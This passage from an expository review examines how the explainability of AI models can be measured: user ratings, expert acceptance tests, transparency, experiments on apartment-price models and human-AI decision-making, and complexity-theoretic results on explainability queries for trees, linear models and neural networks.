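Accuracy did not differ significantly. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content, but the evidence for this is weak. The increases are tiny, and the one for the mismatched text was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). The mismatched text also described the same forecasting model, so parts of it could still have been relevant. In another of the experiments, adding prose to the same figures did not significantly raise confidence.

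In another experiment, the researchers falsified the household's past electricity use, making it low in cold seasons and high in warm ones, so that the forecasts became unreliable. Readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without written explanations, but only 15% with them. The explanations presented the strange figures as if they made sense, which seems to have made readers less suspicious.

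People might react differently. Still, Hong and Roth's human volunteers also became much more confident after reading GPT-4's explanations, while their predictions barely improved.

### Acceptance by an expert

A more demanding approach is to ask an expert to accept or reject an AI's work without knowing that an AI produced it. Saralajew, Shaker and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI*, propose a test with three participants: a lead expert, a second human expert and the AI. It works like this:

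1. The lead expert sets a task, such as analysing a medical specimen.
2. The task goes at random to the AI or the second expert, who returns a solution in the same format, with an explanation if the test requires one.
3. The lead expert accepts or rejects the solution according to written guidelines.
4. After many tasks, the researchers compare the share of solutions accepted from each.

If the lead expert accepts 90% of the human's solutions and 88% of the AI's, the AI performs about as well as the human. To measure the value of explanations, the researchers would run the test with and without explanations and compare the acceptance rates. The design avoids prejudice against machines and uses another person's explanation as the baseline, as Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended.

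Saralajew and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment they proposed but had not yet run. It uses coloured images of numerals that are hard to read for people with a slight red-green colour deficiency. The lead expert has this deficiency and must decide quickly whether the AI has named the right numeral. The explanation highlights where the numeral is. She may accept an answer only if she can see that numeral in the image, so a good explanation should let her accept more answers in the time available.

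The lead expert's acceptance measures explanation rather than persuasion only if she can check the answer. Here she can check it by looking for the numeral herself, and a convincing highlight isn't enough if she still can't see it. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis may have no such check and may accept a wrong answer because the reasons sound right.

The overall acceptance rate would not reveal this. Suppose an AI submits 100 diagnoses, of which 80 are right:

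| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 66% |
| Explanation A | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78% |
| Explanation B | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 92% |

Explanation B gets the highest acceptance rate only because it leads the expert to accept more mistakes. Researchers can detect this by including cases with known answers and counting accepted mistakes separately from accepted correct answers. Saralajew and colleagues also suggest including such cases, but to check that the lead expert follows the guidelines.

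Even then, the test would show that an explanation helps an expert check answers, not that it describes the model. If the AI recognised numerals from a stray mark in the corner of each image, experts would accept its answers more often with an explanation that highlighted the numeral than with a faithful one that highlighted the mark.

The healthcare review shows how easily researchers can shift from measuring understanding to measuring persuasion. An earlier version of its framework defined "explanation power" as whether the reasons given make users understand the model's decision. The reviewers found that studies often measured how convincing the reasons were, so they redefined the term as whether the reasons can make users *accept* the prediction. Fifteen of the 82 studies measured explanation power, some by counting how often people agreed with the AI or changed their minds.

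### Why ratings still matter

Trust and satisfaction are worth measuring in their own right. Miller notes that people's sense of trust affects whether they adopt a system, and that nobody would want an explanation method that made people rely on a model they felt they could not trust. One of the healthcare studies found that people who trusted the AI more were more willing to use it. An explanation won't help doctors if they find it irritating or too long to read between patients, even if it is faithful to the model.

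Low ratings from users are also some evidence that a model is not explainable to them, because an explanation has to be one that its audience can understand and use. If most applicants call the lender's points table confusing, the lender has good reason to doubt that they can use it. Low ratings are therefore often more informative than high ones, although applicants who were turned down may dislike any letter with bad news.

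Experts' ratings may deserve more weight. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that subjective measures work better when the raters know the subject. A credit analyst may notice that a letter leaves out a factor that lenders normally consider, but she can't tell from the letter whether the network used the factors listed there.

Ratings are most useful alongside a test, and the lender could use both with the same people. It could send some volunteers its usual letter and others a placebic one, ask them all how satisfied they are, and then ask which change to their finances would get them approved. If both groups are equally satisfied but only the first can answer the question, the lender will know that people learn something useful from its letter, and that it could not have found this out from the satisfaction scores alone.

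## Do visible workings or better decisions make a model explainable?

A model that nobody can explain can still have visible workings or help people make better decisions. Neither fact is therefore enough to show that a model is explainable, though people may cite either one in addition to ratings, which record opinions.

### Access, documentation and understanding

If a developer publishes the weights of a large language model, anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model on a prompt and record every number it calculates. The model is transparent in the sense that its workings are open to inspection. But if it has 70 billion weights, an engineer who read one per second would need more than 2,000 years to read them all, and even then she would not know why the model preferred one job applicant to another.

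Public weights help outside researchers look for an explanation, although the weights alone don't provide one. Researchers can also use them to check an explanation without relying on the developer, by randomising the model's layers or computing its gradients.

A developer's documentation might accurately describe a model's training data, intended uses and test results. This can help a buyer decide whether to use the model, even if the documentation doesn't explain how the model turns a prompt into an answer.

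A model can also be explainable while its workings are secret. If the lender refuses to publish its four-input formula, the rejected applicant can't inspect it or get an explanation from it. The model is still explainable, because the lender could give her an accurate points table that she can use.

Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, warn that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, specifies what there is to know. She sets aside secrecy and users' lack of training, and asks what can remain opaque even to skilled people with full access. Her "transparency" therefore means knowledge, not just access, and it has three forms:

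- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the system follows, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved.

Someone can have one form without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays can corrupt a balloon-borne telescope's data, which nobody could discover by reading its program. Similarly, the loan applicant could not learn from the formula or the code that a clerk had mistyped her debt. She would need to see the data from her own application.

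Creel notes that an engineer with a neural network's weights and an input could trace every artificial neuron's response and work out the result. In that limited sense, the engineer can know how the code works. But she may still not know why the network classified an image correctly or how much each neuron contributed, so she lacks functional transparency.

### Apartment prices with the formula shown or hidden

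There are obstacles besides size. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, that tested models small enough to fit on a screen. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression.

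The model used either two inputs or eight. Some participants saw its formula (a "clear" model), while others saw only its inputs and its prediction (a "black box"). The two-input formula was:

price = ($350,000 × bathrooms) + ($1,000 × square feet) − $260,000

Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers built the models and chose the ordinary apartments so that both models gave the same rounded predictions, which meant only the presentation differed.

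In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve more. For each of these, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were chosen because the model would overvalue them, since it adds $350,000 for every bathroom even when there are more bathrooms than bedrooms. One of them had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the two-input model valued it at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates.

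The second experiment repeated the first with prices a tenth as high, closer to typical American ones. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw a model, then revised their estimates. The fourth tested whether a warning about unusual apartments would help.

The published test statistics imply the standardised differences below. Each is a gap between groups divided by the typical spread among participants. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

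| Experiment | Predicting the model: clear two-input model against the other three | Following the model: clear two-input against black-box eight-input | Correcting the three-bathroom error: clear against black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 0.88 better | 0.06, not significant | 0.19 worse |
| 2. Lower prices | 0.98 better | 0.06, not significant | 0.34 worse |
| 3. Own estimate first | Not tested | 0.09, not significant | 0.01, not significant |
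| 4. No warning | Not tested | Not tested | 0.37 worse |
| 4. With warning | Not tested | Not tested | 0.00, not significant |

The clear two-input model was by far the easiest to predict. But people did not follow it significantly more closely than the black-box model with eight inputs, although on ordinary apartments they would have done better to accept the model's predictions than to adjust them. The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

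weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.4. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the same two models either (p = 0.205).

In the first two experiments, people who saw a clear model were worse at correcting its mistake on the three-bathroom apartment than people who saw a black box. In the first experiment, their estimates were roughly $37,000 closer to the model's inflated figure. That is a small effect on a price of $1.5 million, but the researchers had expected the opposite.

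The clear two-input model passed the prediction test but failed the error-detection test, with the same participants and screens. A developer who ran only the prediction test would have concluded that this was the best way to present the model. An auditor who has to catch errors would need the error-detection result.

Showing people more of a model can make it harder for them to predict. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-input formula were the least accurate at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, but the pattern appeared both times.

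### Why people missed the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the visible formula caused information overload. People busy with the numbers may have overlooked the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers also suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who could predict the model well would have been looking at a figure that was too high. In the third experiment, participants saw their own earlier estimate instead, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared.

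To separate these causes, the fourth experiment dropped the step in which people predicted the model's output. It used only two-input models and two trap apartments, the three-bathroom one and an even stranger version with 350 square feet. Half of the 800 participants were told, in red text, that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and were asked to take this into account.

Without the message, people with the clear model again stayed closer to its inflated predictions, so the earlier guess could not have been the whole cause. The message helped people move away from those predictions, and with it the clear and black-box groups no longer differed significantly on either apartment.

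This supports the overload account but doesn't prove it. For the 350-square-foot apartment, the standardised gap between the clear and black-box groups fell from 0.35 to 0.16, which could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger for the other apartment, where the gap fell from 0.37 to zero. The experiment also didn't measure overload directly, and it would be a little surprising if a formula with only three numbers overwhelmed anyone. People may instead have assumed that a formula they could read already took the important facts into account.

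Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the visible formula to design the traps. They could see that it placed a high value on bathrooms, so they knew which apartments it would get wrong. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the formula therefore helped researchers who were looking for faults, although it hindered online workers who were estimating a series of prices. The experiments covered one kind of model and one subject, and the participants were laypeople, so property valuers might do better.

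In the 2021 version of the paper, the researchers conclude that people's behaviour, rather than intuitive appeal, must define what is interpretable. But in this study, what counted as interpretable by that standard depended on which ability they tested.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

If explanations are meant to help people decide, researchers can measure whether people decide better with them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that explanations had raised people's accuracy in earlier studies of this kind, but the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. People could therefore have improved just by agreeing with it more often. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

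Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Of the 1,626 participants, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw explanations. The explanations were highlights of influential words or passages for the reviews, and short written arguments for the logic questions.

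On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone, which the researchers call complementary performance. Those who also saw an explanation of the AI's choice reached 88%, which was not a significant change. Explanations didn't significantly improve results on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

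The averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's choice helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there.

Comparing people who have an AI and explanations with people who have neither therefore mostly measures how good the AI is.

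Larger collections of studies confirm that how well people and AI perform together depends on much more than explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code studies of generative AI, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 on a standardised scale similar to the one above. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35.

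Vaccaro and colleagues found larger improvements over people alone in studies where the AI gave explanations than in studies where it didn't (p = 0.002). This is more encouraging than Bansal and colleagues' result, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the difference, because the studies with explanations may also have used better AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

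An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, covering 74 studies, had found no benefit from explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed those studies and asked whether participants had learned the right answer after each case. Again, the comparison is with the better of the person and the AI:

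| Results from studies with explanations | Number of results | Standardised difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on the right answer | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback on the right answer | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. That is plausible, since a reader learns little from a highlighted word until she has seen how often such highlights accompany mistakes. But there are few data behind the result with feedback, and none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Even when Bansal and colleagues told participants the right answer after every case, explanations helped no more than showing the AI's confidence did.

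### Good decisions without understanding

An accurate model can improve decisions even if nobody understands it. Suppose a loan officer working alone judges 70 of 100 applications correctly, and a neural network judges 90 correctly. If she always follows the network, she will also get 90 right without knowing how it works.

Now suppose she has a rule that she understands completely, such as approving everyone who earns more than £30,000, but it is right about only 60 applications. If she followed it, she would get fewer right than the 70 she gets without it. Understanding the rule could help her only if she could then tell when to follow it. She would make better decisions with the network, even though the rule is fully explainable.

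In the first apartment experiment, people with any of the four models estimated ordinary prices much more accurately than people without one, and hiding the formula made no meaningful difference. Bansal and colleagues list the average errors as $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model itself. The second trap apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000, but the two-input formula valued it at $1,190,000. People with a model estimated its price less accurately than people without one, even though half of those with a model could see exactly how it worked.

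Even when an explanation itself improves people's decisions, the improvement may not come from understanding the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) re-analysed an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps marking the words that LIME identified as influential raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Heatmaps marking random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. The random heatmaps contained no information about which words the model used, so perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully.

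### When a better decision is the purpose

Guo and colleagues nevertheless argue that explanations are valuable only for what people can do with them, and that researchers should judge them by a specified decision. The researcher states the possible actions, the uncertain facts, and the payoff for each outcome. For a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy, the payoff might be 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy, and a value in between for no biopsy. Everyone in the test sees the case and the model's prediction. As in a prediction test, only one group also gets the explanation, but here the researcher compares the groups' average payoffs.

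The researchers also calculate how much improvement is possible. They imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who knows how every piece of information relates to the truth. They then compare her payoff when she sees each case's details with her payoff when she knows only the overall odds. If the difference is small, no explanation could help much, so the experiment is a poor test.

An explanation computed only from a case and the model's prediction provably adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker, because she could already work out everything it contains from those two things. Explanations help real people because they miss some of that information. An explanation's value therefore depends on who uses it, just as explainability depends on the audience.

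Guo and colleagues found that most of the explanations of reviews added almost no relevant information beyond what people's own judgements already captured, which helps to interpret Bansal and colleagues' result. The same explanation methods might do better on a task that people find harder, so one failure to improve decisions is weak evidence that a model is unexplainable.

When the stated purpose of an explanation is a better decision, Guo and colleagues are right to measure decisions. If a hospital wants explanations to improve biopsy decisions, one that never does so has failed, even if it is faithful and doctors enjoy reading it. But Merry and colleagues' 2021 definition requires a good explanation to be accurate as well as useful. Random heatmaps that improved decisions would pass the decision test without being accurate, though a hospital could reasonably use them as a reading aid.

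The benefit of an explanation also has to match its purpose. A lender might show that its explanations help loan officers avoid bad loans, but that would not show that they help rejected applicants get approved.

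## Can explainability be measured by computational difficulty?

Instead of running experiments with people, some researchers look for a property of the model that they can measure or prove. The simplest is the model's size. A more ambitious one is how much computation it takes to answer questions about the model.

### Counting a model's parts

Common measures of size include the number of inputs, the number of rules, the depth of a decision tree and the number of nonzero weights. They can be useful for comparing models of the same kind, but they don't share a unit.

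Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: an income of £30,000 or more (*income*), repayments below a third of income (*debt*), and no missed payments (*record*). The lender could write this model in at least three ways:

- *A weighted sum.* Each condition earns one point, and two points are enough for approval.
- *A list of rules.* Approve if income and debt hold. Otherwise, approve if income and record hold. Otherwise, approve if debt and record hold. Otherwise, reject.
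- *A decision tree.* Ask about income, then debt. If both hold, approve, and if neither does, reject. If only one holds, ask about record and let that decide.

All three make the same decision about every applicant, but the sum has three weights, the list has six conditions, and the tree has five questions, because debt and record each appear on two branches. Nobody knows how many weights are as hard to understand as one question. Operation counts put all three on one scale, but in Slack and colleagues' experiment they helped predict people's accuracy only for trees.

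A model's size can also be a poor guide to how long its explanations have to be. If an applicant fails on income but meets the other two conditions, the tree checks all three before approving her. Her debt and record alone guarantee approval, so a third of the path is redundant. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, 2022) proves that for some functions the redundancy in a tree's paths can be arbitrarily large, and reports redundancy in trees from several learning algorithms and in many published trees. The paper concludes that decision trees are not interpretable if "interpretable" means having short explanations.

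Rule lists can mislead in the opposite direction. An applicant who meets only the income condition reaches the last rule, "otherwise, reject", which has no conditions. To justify the rejection, the lender has to show that none of the earlier rules applied, which requires two facts, that she failed the debt condition and that she failed the record condition. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) makes this point about rule lists in general.

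### Explainability queries

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) call one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its models' outputs are easier for a computer to answer. These questions, called explainability queries, must be precise enough to have a definite answer. To keep the mathematics simple, they consider only models whose inputs and outputs are yes or no.

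The lender's two-of-three model is small enough to answer their queries by hand. Take an applicant who meets all three conditions:

- *Minimum change required* is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the result. If she failed any one condition, the other two would still get her approved, so the answer is two.
- *Minimum sufficient reason* is the smallest set of her inputs that guarantees the result, whatever the other inputs are. Income alone isn't enough, because the model rejects people who meet only that condition. Any two conditions are enough, so the answer is again two.
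- *Check sufficient reason* starts from a given set of inputs and asks whether it guarantees the result. For income and debt the answer is yes, and for income alone it is no.
- *Count completions* fixes some inputs and counts how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval. If income is fixed as met, debt and record can take four combinations, and the model approves three of them. The applicant's chance of approval is therefore 75%, if the four are equally likely.

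In symbols, a set S of inputs is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if

f(x_S ; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z

where the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and all the others take their values from z.

The two queries for a smallest number can have different answers. For an applicant who meets only the income and debt conditions, a single change is enough to reverse her approval, but her smallest sufficient reason contains two conditions.

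### Easy and hard problems

With three conditions there are only eight possible applicants, and anyone can check them all. Each extra condition doubles the number. A computer that checks a billion applicants a second would need about a second for 30 conditions and more than 36 years for 60. Complexity theory studies which problems have a method that avoids this kind of growth. It sorts them into classes:

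- **P** contains yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
- **NP** contains problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. If someone suggests two changes that would reverse a neural network's decision, running the network once will confirm it. Finding the two changes may take far longer. In the related class **coNP**, it is the answer no that has a quick check.
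- **Σ₂ᵖ**, the class above NP, contains problems for which even checking a suggestion can be hard. To confirm that a set of inputs is a sufficient reason for a network's output, a computer has to rule out every combination of the other inputs that would change it.
- **#P** contains counting problems, such as how many combinations lead to approval. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether there is one.

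A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

Barceló and colleagues define one class of models as strictly more interpretable than another, for a given query, if the query falls in some complexity class for the first and is hard for a strictly larger complexity class for the second.

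### Trees, linear models and networks

They applied it to three kinds of model: decision diagrams, perceptrons and ordinary neural networks. Decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, and the ones they used never test the same input twice on one path. A perceptron compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
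|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Most of these results fit the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks. They don't show which of the first two is easier to interpret, because one query is easier to answer for trees and another is easier for linear models.

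The two-of-three tree helps show why trees do worse when the task is to find the smallest sufficient reason. Three of its branches end in rejection. The applicant who meets all three conditions differs from the first branch on debt and record, from the second on income and debt, and from the third on income and record. A sufficient reason has to block all three branches, so it must include at least one condition from each pair. Any two conditions are enough. A large tree may have thousands of rejecting branches, each with its own set of conditions that would block it, and some conditions may block many more branches than others. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete, even for plain trees.

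In a linear model, each input contributes the same amount whatever the other inputs are. A computer can sort the applicant's inputs by how much they favour the result and keep them, largest first, until the rest can no longer reverse it.

Counting is easier with a decision tree than with a linear model because the tree's branches divide the applicants into separate groups. If the income condition is met, the branch where the debt condition also holds covers two combinations and approves both. The branch where the debt condition fails covers the other two and approves one, so three combinations are approved in total. A linear model has no such groups, so the computer must count how many combinations of weights reach the threshold. That is easy when all the weights are equal, but no fast method works for every set of weights unless P equals NP.

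Linear models are less weak at counting than the table suggests. A fast method gives the exact count when the weights are small whole numbers, and another gives a close approximation for any weights. An approximation is likely to be enough for an applicant, who is unlikely to care whether her chance of approval is 75% or 74.9%. Under standard assumptions, even a good approximation is hard to compute for networks.

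The entries in the table are theorems that depend on no unproven assumptions, but concluding that one entry is harder than another does require an assumption. Most of the comparisons assume that P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe. If P equaled NP, all the yes-or-no queries in the table would be in P for all three kinds of model. The comparison between decision diagrams and networks on the smallest sufficient reason requires the stronger assumption that NP differs from Σ₂ᵖ.

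The table also doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because these queries are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues used a finer theory, which treats the number of changes as small, to show that the minimum change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. Their result assumes limited precision in the weights and a less familiar separation between complexity classes, and it doesn't cover the comparison between 6 layers and 12.

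### Questions about all applicants

The queries so far concern one applicant at a time. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies queries whose answers must hold for every applicant. A *global* sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values, whatever they are, determine the result. For the two-of-three model, it contains all three conditions, because when an applicant meets one condition and fails another, the result depends on the third.

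| Smallest sufficient reason for | One applicant | All applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | P |
| Perceptrons | P | coNP-complete |
| Neural networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

The global question is easier for trees and networks, which is surprising because it covers more cases. It is easier because one output can have an enormous number of sufficient reasons from which nothing can be removed, while a model has only one such global reason. Suppose a different lender approves anyone who meets either the income condition or both the debt and record conditions, and an applicant meets all three. A computer that drops income first is left with debt and record, can't drop either, and misses the shorter answer of income alone. The order of removal makes no difference for a global reason, because an input belongs in the set if it ever affects anyone's result.

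It can be difficult to tell whether an input to a linear model ever changes a decision. Suppose applicants need at least 16 points, and four conditions are worth 6, 10, 14 and 1. The 1-point condition could matter only to someone who scored exactly 15 on the others, which is impossible because 6, 10 and 14 are all even. A count of nonzero weights would still include it. With dozens of irregular weights, a computer may have to search a vast number of combinations to establish that an input never matters.

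These results imply that the ranking depends on what a person wants to know. A rejected applicant wants a reason for her own result, which is easier to compute for a linear model than for a tree. Whether gender ever affects a decision, which an auditor might want to know, is a global question and easier to answer for a tree.

A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of the other inputs, however unlikely, so it can be very long. Bassan, Huang and Katz study a looser version in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), which only has to hold with a chosen probability. In the two-of-three model, income alone is enough if that probability is set at 75%.

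With the looser version, however, adding an input to a reason can weaken it. Suppose an applicant meets the requirements for income and debt but not record. Fixing her income leaves her approved in 75% of the combinations, but fixing both her income and her poor record leaves her approved in only 50%. Dropping inputs one at a time therefore no longer reliably finds a short reason. Even for decision trees, it is NP-hard to find a reason of this kind that can't be shortened by removing inputs. When the probability is an average over all applicants, extra inputs never lower it, and the problem becomes easy again. If the average is taken over a fixed dataset, the problem is easy even for neural networks.

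### Realistic applicants only

Some combinations of inputs never occur. Suppose that, in practice, everyone with low debt also has a clean record. Low debt is then enough to guarantee an applicant's approval, because it implies a clean record. Ignoring combinations that never occur therefore reduces the smallest sufficient reason from two conditions to one. Deletion tests raise the same issue when they use inputs unlike anything in the model's training data.

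To ignore such cases, a computer needs a way to recognise them. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) considers using a second model to recognise them. If the second model is a neural network, queries about a tree or a linear model become as hard as queries about the network. For example, the query for the minimum change required goes from P to NP-complete for both trees and linear models. Recognising a realistic loan applicant or photograph is often harder than the original classification, so a developer may well want to use a network for it.

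Even a linear detector can make queries about a linear model computationally hard. One of the two sums can require a total of at least some amount while the other requires at most that amount, so a computer has to find inputs that hit the total exactly, which is an NP-complete problem. Trees avoid this because a tree and a tree-based detector can be merged into a single decision diagram without much growth, and the queries stay in the same complexity classes.

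So the advantage of a simple model depends partly on letting explanations cover cases that could never arise. If explanations are restricted to realistic people, an exact answer may be hard to compute even for a model that fits on one line. Amir and colleagues note that detectors are only approximations, so the extra computation doesn't guarantee the right answer.

### Ensembles and additive models

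An ensemble combines the votes of several models. Random forests, for instance, are ensembles of decision trees, and people usually regard them as black boxes even though each tree is readable. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied why ensembles are hard to interpret. For an ensemble of trees, finding the minimum change required is NP-complete. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for a single tree and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for an ensemble.

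If the number of trees is unlimited, the queries stay hard even when every tree has a small fixed size. For any fixed number of trees, every query in the study is in P except the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete even for a single tree. By contrast, a vote between just two linear models makes it hard to check a sufficient reason or find the minimum change, and with five, the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

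Bassan and colleagues conclude that, in practice, a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones. This is sound advice for computing explanations, but only up to a point, because the time their methods take grows roughly as mᵏ for k trees with m leaves each. With 100 leaves per tree, three trees give a million combinations, but ten give 10²⁰, which is too many to compute even though the problem is formally in P. The advice might also be wrong for human readers, since people in Slack and colleagues' experiment made more mistakes as the path through a tree got longer.

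*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) examines additive models, which many researchers call interpretable. These models pass each input through its own curve and add up the results. If each input has only a few possible values, finding the smallest sufficient reason and finding the minimum change are both in P for any curves. If the inputs are continuous, both queries stay in P for smooth curves made of simple polynomials, but become hard when each curve comes from a neural network or a set of boosted trees. For smooth curves, detecting an input that never matters is hard when each input has a few possible values, but in P when the inputs are continuous. Developers therefore can't tell which queries they can answer efficiently just from knowing that a model is additive.

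### The length of the shortest program

A query measures how hard it is to get an answer out of a model as it happens to be written. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, instead measures the complexity of what the model does. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates the model f, and defines the best accuracy available for a budget of k bits:

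ε_f(k) = the smallest error between f and g, over every g with K(g) ≤ k

K puts sums, rules and trees on one scale. All three versions of the two-of-three model have the same complexity, and so would a network with a million weights that made the same decisions. But no program can compute K for every model. A developer can find an upper limit by writing a program that makes the same decisions as the model and measuring its length, but can't generally tell whether a much shorter one exists.

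Rao's central theorem states that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. This follows almost immediately from the definition of complexity. If a shorter program gave the same output on every input, it would count as a program for the model, and the model's complexity would be lower. The theorem also guarantees only one difference. A model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion possible inputs, and an explanation that got only one of them wrong would be accurate enough for almost anyone.

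A second, much stronger theorem from Rao is false as stated. It considers functions that assign yes or no at random to each combination of n binary inputs, which gives a table of 2ⁿ outputs. According to the theorem, almost every such function is so irregular that any program slightly more than n bits shorter than the table must be wrong on at least a quarter of the input combinations. But a program can copy the table, leave out 3n entries and answer "no" for those. For large n, this program is short enough for the theorem to apply, yet it makes at most 3n mistakes. With 20 inputs, that would be at most 60 errors among 1,048,576 entries.

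The proof goes wrong where it adds up the chances that each short program matches the function, because there are too many programs for the total to be small. The same argument works for programs shorter than about 18% of the table. But a random function has no pattern to learn or explain, so even the corrected theorem has little relevance to models trained on real data.

Another of Rao's theorems gives a minimum error for explaining any smooth function. The theorem fails for a constant function, because a tiny program reproduces it perfectly.

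Rao also claims to prove that regulators cannot pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error all at once. The proof shows that a simple explanation of a complex model must contain some error, but the result also requires that error to be too large to neglect, which Rao assumes without proof. Simple explanations of large networks may well be seriously inaccurate, but a developer would have to measure how inaccurate they are.

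A short program can also be hard to understand. A few lines of code could approve applicants according to the digits of pi, and nobody could predict the decisions without running it. A program that lists a thousand prices is much longer, but anyone can look up a price in it. Rao's limits also apply only to explanations that substitute for the model over a range of inputs. An explanation such as "Your income and debt were enough for approval" can be exactly right about one applicant, however long the model's program is.

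### Fast answers and understandable ones

Query difficulty has a firmer basis than program length, because the theorems are sound and computers can answer many of the queries. But it is still not a close measure of explainability.

The results describe how the work of answering queries grows with model size across whole classes of models. A perceptron is a neural network with no hidden layers, so the class of neural networks includes every perceptron. The two-of-three sum therefore belongs to the hard class, even though every query about it is easy to answer. NP-completeness doesn't apply to a single model, so this approach can't show whether the model a lender actually uses is explainable.

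The results also describe the worst case, so a problem can be NP-complete and still be manageable for most of the models that people build. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) argues that polynomial time is not the only useful target. SAT solvers, programs that search for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions, have computed explanations for tree-based models, which are often of moderate size. *ExplAIner* introduces a language in which users can write their own queries, and proves that a computer can evaluate any fixed query about a decision tree with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver.

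Researchers wanted a choice of queries because no single kind of explanation suits every user, model or application. This variety also makes it hard to rank models by explainability. Arenas and colleagues examined an earlier, less restricted query language and found that it can express questions about decision trees that are hard for Σ₂ᵖ, as well as questions that are hard for each higher level of the polynomial hierarchy. Whether decision trees count as easy to explain therefore depends on which questions a researcher includes.

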